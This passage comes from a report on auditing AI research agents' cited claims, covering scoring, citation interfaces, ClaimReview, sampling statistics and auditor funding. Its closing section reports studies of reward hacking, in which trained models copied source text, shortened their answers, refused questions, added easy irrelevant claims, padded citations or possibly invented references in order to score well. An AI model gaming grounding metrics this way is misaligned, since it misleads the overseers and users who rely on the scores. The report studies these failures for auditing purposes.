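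Counting all failures equally would treat claim 6 like claim 11. *AgenticFinBench* deducts 3 points out of 100 for an error that doesn't weaken what the question asks for, 12 for one that weakens a substantive fact, and 25 for one that reverses the core conclusion. If several claims share the same underlying error, it deducts points only once. Where auditing had reversed the order of two answers, financial experts agreed with these graded scores 66% of the time, compared with 55% for a flat deduction per false claim.

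### Formats that could carry the record

A real auditor may not get a log as useful as Port Ellery's. Anthropic (*Citations*), OpenAI (its web search tool) and Google Cloud (*GroundingMetadata*) document interfaces that return part of the record to developers.

| Interface | Exact passage | Searches | Opened pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with its position in the document | Outside its scope, because the developer supplies the documents | Outside its scope |
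| OpenAI | No, the citation gives an address and title | Usually | Yes, with reasoning models |
| Google Cloud | For documents in a developer's own collection, but not for web pages | Yes | No separate field |

Anthropic's citation format would help most with claim 11. Software splits a document into sentences, and each citation returns the cited sentences with their page or character numbers, so a reader could see at once that the press release mentions two beaches. But the interface doesn't guarantee a citation for every value, and it can't cite a scanned page without extractable text.

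The documentation describes the passages as supporting each claim. Anthropic's launch announcement (2025) makes a stronger, causal claim by describing them as the passages Claude "uses to generate responses". A returned passage can't establish that Claude used it to generate the response.

Google's format links segments of an answer to sources. It also has a field for confidence that a source supports a segment, but the field is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models. None of the three interfaces has a documented field for evidence that the system looked for and didn't find.

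ClaimReview is code that fact-checkers add to an article so that search engines can recognise it as a fact-check. According to Poynter (2025), they have tagged more than 250,000 articles with it. Full Fact's *Basic Usage of Claim Review* describes fields for the claim, who made it, where it appeared and the rating. Full Fact leaves the numerical ratings empty because it doesn't use a scale, but the format still mainly records the verdict.

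When Full Fact's researchers wrote *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), how to include the evidence was still an open question. Full Fact's *Citing Evidence* suggests listing the main sources in an existing "citation" field. It warns that a fact-check may cite a study to criticise it, which software could not tell from a bare list. It also recommends linking to research papers by DOI, a permanent identifier, so that software can watch for retractions. In one case, a journal retracted a paper on face masks that Full Fact had already criticised, and the retraction was available in machine-readable form.

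ClaimReview has since lost its most prominent use. Google (2025) announced in June that it would stop displaying several kinds of tagged content in search results because they weren't commonly used. Full Fact objected in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that the plainer results omit the fact-checker's conclusion. It cited figures showing that people in the EU had seen tagged fact-checks more than 120 million times in six months of 2024. Glenn Kessler, who helped develop the idea of ClaimReview, hopes that AI systems will use the tags.

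### Rules that ask for evidence

Companies' own rules cover parts of the record. Google required fact-checks to contain traceable analysis with references to primary sources before it would display them, according to Full Fact. OpenAI requires developers who display its web search results to show citations as prominent, clickable links. The Port Ellery answer could meet OpenAI's rule even if the cited pages don't support its claims, because the rule only governs how links look.

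A research proposal from February 2026 goes much further. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a standard for research agents with four measures:

- the share of claims that a reader can trace back to sources;
- the share of citations whose source supports the claim;
- the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses;
- the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

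They want agents to produce a graph that links claims to sources through reasoning steps and labels each link as supporting or contradicting. The labels would solve the problem of citing a study to criticise it. Conflicts would also be easier to find than in a log, because a log records actions and the auditor has to work out which evidence belongs to which claim.

The proposal counts conflicts only among the sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent that searches less has fewer to disclose. The worked example gives two explanations for the same score, one based on four citations and the other on four claims, but it has only three claims. The reasoning steps in the graph may be only the model's own description of its work. If so, they need the same "unverified" label as claim 20.

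### Judging a system from a sample

An auditor needs a random sample of claims to estimate how often a system fails, because one rejected answer doesn't show that. If the true failure rate were 5% per claim, the chance that 59 independent claims would all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller. So 59 passes without a failure support a rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

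The same test would often reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). Checking 93 claims and allowing one failure gives the same protection against bad systems, and the 1% system would then pass 76% of the time. The auditor has to choose the rule before seeing the results, because adding claims after a failure would make it easier for a bad system to pass.

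These figures also assume that the auditor catches every failure. If the auditor misses half of them, 59 apparent passes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The calculation doesn't work for 59 claims from the same few answers, because those claims aren't independent. In the Port Ellery answer, claims 11 to 13 all rely on a snippet of one press release. If the agent had opened the page, it might have avoided two failures at once. Claims in the same answer also share a question, a set of search results and any misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

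A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If *n* claims come from answers with *m* claims each, and *r* is the correlation between two claims in the same answer, the sample is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent claims. With three answers of 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, 60 claims are worth about 12.5. A system with a 5% failure rate would get through a sample of that value roughly half the time.

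The simplest solution is to draw 59 answers at random and check one random claim from each. An auditor who has already checked whole answers can instead calculate the uncertainty by resampling questions, as *AgenticFinBench* does. A rate per claim also needs a rate per answer beside it, because the two can differ widely. In *AgenticFinBench*, hallucinations made up between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims, depending on the system, but between 0.9% and 47% of answers contained at least one.

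The sample also has to resemble the questions people ask. In the same study, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 12.2% for direct lookups to 19.6% for the most complex tasks. If 59 claims about opening hours passed, that would be weak evidence of how well the system answers questions about whether a policy worked.

### Cost and choice of auditor

If checking each claim took ten minutes, checking 59 claims would take almost ten hours. Rasheed and colleagues argue that verifying a claim should take far less effort than producing it. That is difficult when an agent writes a report in minutes, so people can't check everything.

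Software can do the easy checks first. In the Port Ellery answer, it could flag the four claims without a source and the three that cite a page the agent never opened, which together include all three rejected claims. A person would still have to judge the flagged claims and find the problems with claims 6, 14 and 15. This division also suits people's strengths, since the experts in Huang and colleagues' study were much better at settling a specific dispute than at spotting errors unaided.

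The operator has the logs but also an interest in a good result. An outside auditor usually lacks that interest but can't see the logs. The independent assessors used by fact-checking networks are a partial model, but an auditor of AI answers would also have to choose the sample, because the operator could leave out bad answers. Real conversations may be private, so the auditor might have to use test questions or ask users for permission.

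Fact-checkers have relevant skills but little money. Ryan reports that three-quarters of the more than 100 fact-checkers in an IFCN survey described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and that more than a third had cut staff in 2025. AI companies could pay them, but that could create a new dependence. In an earlier survey, organisations in Meta's fact-checking programme received about 45% of their revenue from Meta on average, and Meta then ended the programme in the United States. Several companies could pay into a fund without having any say over who does the auditing, which would reduce that dependence.

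### Training a system to pass

Once developers know the criteria, they can train models to meet them, and the easiest way may not be the one the auditor intended. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. They then tried two standard defences against gaming.

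| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied from sources | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87% | 39% | 74 | 6% | 46% |
| Reward for support | 99% | 73% | 14 | 0% | 28% |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92% | 39% | 60 | 15% | 42% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 | 65% | 20% |

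The reward produced almost perfect support, but the answers became very short and less often contained the right information. A penalty for copying stopped it, but the model then refused most questions. Many of its remaining sentences were empty because the question alone supported them, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

Copying can help a fact-checker, who can verify a quotation more easily than a paraphrase. Pham and colleagues found that sentences the original model wrote were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. A high score after training may therefore show only that the model has stopped writing its own sentences, and gives little reason to trust the model when it has to combine sources.

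Their solution rewards only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the passages support. It compares each sentence with all other sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence doesn't benefit from being in a good answer. In the median case, this cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones, but two AI judges rated the answers about as good overall as the original model's.

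A system can also pass by adding easy claims. The reward examined in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gave a true but irrelevant claim the same credit as a relevant one. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained on such measures added general statements that were correct but less relevant. Its answers won 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%.

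A model may also pad its citations. *Thomson* (2026) describes a training reward for citing distinct sources, meant to stop a model from repeatedly citing the same easily found source. That reward could encourage a model to cite five articles based on one press release. Training rewards may also lead models to invent references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to test whether models do this because training rewards answers that look supported, or because the real references are hard to produce.

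Auditors can make gaming harder by keeping their sample secret and using a different checker from the one the developer trained against. They also have to measure whether the answer is still useful. If the agent deleted the ten claims that failed or needed a warning, every remaining claim about Port Ellery would pass. The user would learn the size of the deposit, the rules for small shops and the fall in container litter, but not whether the deposit had worked.
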